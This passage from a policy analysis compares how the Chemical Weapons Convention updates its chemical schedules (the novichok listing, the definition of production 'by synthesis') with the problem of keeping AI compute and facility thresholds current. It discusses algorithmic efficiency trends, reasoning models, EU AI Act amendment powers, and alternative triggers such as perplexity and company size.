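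Several governments, including Russia's, called for changes to the schedules in April, but six months passed before any member state filed the formal proposal this required. Kelle (2022), a former OPCW official, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the governments didn't fully appreciate that a member state had to file one.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
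|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 | 0 |
| December 14, 2018 | The Director-General circulates an evaluation | 59 |
| January 14, 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| April 9, 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| November 27, 2019 | The Conference adopts the proposal | 407 |
| June 7, 2020 | The change takes effect | 600 |

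Russia had proposed five additions of its own. The Council rejected the package in February 2019, largely because OPCW staff had concluded that one of the five didn't qualify for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. After Russia revised its package, the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its additions.

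The objections delayed the change by about eight months. Without them, it could have taken effect in October 2019 instead of June 2020, the date given in the OPCW's consolidated text (2019).

The new list proved incomplete within three months. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. The drafters had tried to avoid such gaps by defining each family in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) with a general formula that covers many related molecules.

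Listing the chemicals also did little to inform inspectors about them. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) found that a lack of information about the new entries was still hampering verification, and urged governments to share what they knew.

### When the definition ages and the number doesn't

Only chemicals made "by synthesis" count towards the OCPF thresholds. The phrase clearly covers production in a chemical reactor, but governments have not agreed whether it covers production by modified yeast.

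Suppose a company ferments sugar into 10,000 tonnes of an organic acid at one site each year. If fermentation counts as synthesis, the site produces 50 times the 200-tonne threshold. If it doesn't, the company has nothing to declare, however much it makes.

In 2012, the OPCW's scientific advisers recommended that the term "produced by synthesis" cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. They repeated this several times, most recently in the *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018). Governments were still holding consultations on "bio-mediated processes" in 2024, according to the OPCW.

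It is reasonable to be cautious about broadening the definition, because doing so could add many irrelevant plants to a list that already has many. The 2018 report found that biological processes didn't appear suitable for making traditional chemical weapons, although they can make toxins. The advisers suggested studying how easily plants that use these processes could switch to making scheduled chemicals, then deciding whether to exempt some of them or revise the thresholds.

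Even under a broader definition, some biotechnology plants that make medicines or fragrances in small volumes would stay below 200 tonnes.

### Why compute thresholds age faster

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a better model each year because researchers keep finding more efficient methods, whereas a tonne of phosgene is as dangerous today as it was when negotiators wrote the Convention.

The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, with a range for algorithmic efficiency that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes from a 2024 study.

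| Trend | Change per year | Change over three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 3.3× |
| Reduction in compute needed for the same performance | 2–6× | 8–216× |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 125× |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 16× |

The second rate is by far the least certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same level with different amounts of compute. Its estimates of the yearly savings in compute range from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but the paper warns that the method is unreliable and the data sparse.

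Algorithmic progress also depends on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares its results with an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in ten years, or about 2.7× a year. For very small training runs, the paper finds that the gain could have been only 20× over the decade. At 2023 levels of compute, it attributes 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which most language models now use. A threshold could therefore work well for several years and then suddenly fail when someone invents a better design.

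To see what three years do to a fixed threshold, suppose that a law sets one at 10²⁶ FLOP, that a run of this size costs $100 million in computing, and that the largest runs are just reaching it. Suppose also that algorithms become 3× more efficient each year. After three years:

- a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $30 million;
- a model as good as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model needs only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $1.1 million;
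- the largest runs use about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The threshold then misses new models that are as capable as the ones it was written for, while covering models trained with less than 1% of the compute used at the frontier. A regulator would have to divide the threshold by 27 to keep covering the same abilities, or multiply it by 125 to cover only the frontier.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the rule's purpose. If an ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the threshold should fall. The argument for raising it is that leading developers reach each new ability first, which gives everyone else time to study it and prepare defenses before it spreads. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this benefit of responsible frontier development, but the benefit depends on someone building the defenses.

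Facility thresholds have the same problem. Under these assumptions, three years from now a cluster of 37 H100-equivalents could do work that takes 1,000 today. Over the same period, if the world's stock of AI compute grew as fast as quarterly chip sales, the number of sites above 1,000 would rise from a middle estimate of 1,600 to about 11,000 through growth of existing clusters, or 25,000 through construction of more clusters of the same sizes.

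### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

A model threshold relies on training compute being a good guide to what a model can do. It has become a less reliable guide since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes improvements after the main training run as far cheaper than the run itself, and most published estimates leave them out. The more a developer spends on reinforcement learning, the more these estimates leave out.

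A law can count this compute, as the EU's does, but checking the total is harder. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, which could look like ordinary customer use from outside the data center.

Reasoning models are also more capable for the same amount of training compute. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year throughout. These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning and how much from letting models think for longer.

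Computation used to run a model does not count towards its training FLOP, so a developer could keep a model below 10²⁵ training FLOP and make up part of the difference by giving it more time to think, or by running many copies and choosing the best answer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level. A model that a regulator considered harmless at its release could therefore become more capable later because users could afford to run it for longer.

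A facility threshold holds up better here because it counts chips whatever they are doing.

### Giving someone the power to change the number

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without new legislation. The European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block a change within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. This process is faster than the Convention's simplified procedure, and no single government can delay it.

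But the Commission also has to decide to act. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The rules became enforceable on August 2 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

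The Commission has some reason to be careful, since a company planning a long training run needs to know which rules will apply when the run ends. The Commission could address this by announcing changes several months ahead.

Scheduled reviews make outdated thresholds harder to ignore. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature still has to pass them. The Convention's record suggests that reviews alone are not enough. Its members hold a review conference about every five years, each with a scientific report. These reports have included the advice on biological production, but the issue remains unresolved.

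A review works better if doing nothing has consequences. For example, a law could halve its threshold each year unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it unchanged.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A law could also cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. The threshold would then rise automatically, and the number of covered models would probably stay manageable.

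A threshold set relative to the largest models suits rules meant for leading developers. It is a poor way to control a specific danger, because a model could fall out of coverage without becoming any safer. It also depends on information that developers often keep secret, so a company might not know whether the law covered its model until a rival had disclosed a larger one. A regulator could fix this by collecting the figures privately and publishing one number each year.

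### Triggers other than compute

Company size is the simplest alternative, and the FRONTIER Act already uses revenue and spending to sort developers into tiers. A spending threshold still works when a company moves its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning. It becomes outdated as the industry grows, but much more slowly than a FLOP threshold. Its main weakness is that an efficient small company can build a dangerous model without spending much.

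Another option is to measure the model itself. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a law could cover any model whose perplexity is below a set limit.

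Perplexity has an advantage over training FLOP because a more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity even if the compute stays the same. A perplexity threshold would therefore not need an estimate of algorithmic progress.

A perplexity limit alone, though, would be easy to get around. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its model that way. The measure would also be easier to game than an ordinary test because the company would want a bad score. For instance, it could train the model to spread its probabilities more evenly without changing which word it ranks as most likely. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, especially for models that have only been pre-trained.

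### What a facility registry could use

Perplexity and tests of dangerous capabilities assess individual models, so they belong in rules on models. They are no use for a facility registry, because a data center can run many models or none.

Company size would work only as a supplement, for example to identify owners who should file one list of all their sites. Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute is outside the top AI companies, so a registry limited to those companies would miss many large sites.

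A threshold that rises with the size of the largest data center would suit the inspection tiers. In the illustrative scheme, the top tier starts at 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's size. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the threshold stayed at 7% of the largest site, it would then be about 250,000, and inspectors could concentrate on the sites that had grown most.

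Using the same rule for the declaration threshold would be a mistake. A registry that used Pilz and colleagues' cutoff of 1% of the leading system would have stopped covering a cluster of 1,000 H100s by 2025, even though better algorithms had made the cluster more useful for training.

The declaration threshold should therefore be a fixed number that a regulator reviews every year and can lower. Lowering it to 37 H100-equivalents to keep up with algorithmic progress would be impractical, because tens of thousands of sites would have to register. Well before that point, the regulator would probably make better use of its time by examining chip sales records than by collecting more site declarations.

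A national regulator could make these changes alone, but an international registry would need its members' consent. A registry that copied the Convention's simplified procedure could take 360 days to make an undisputed change, and frontier training compute would grow almost fivefold in that time. The novichok change took 600 days, in which compute would grow about 14-fold. Negotiators could avoid most of this delay by writing the formula for the inspection tiers into the treaty, so that each year's update needed only new data. They could also let a technical body lower the declaration threshold within agreed limits, and use the slower procedure only for changes outside those limits.
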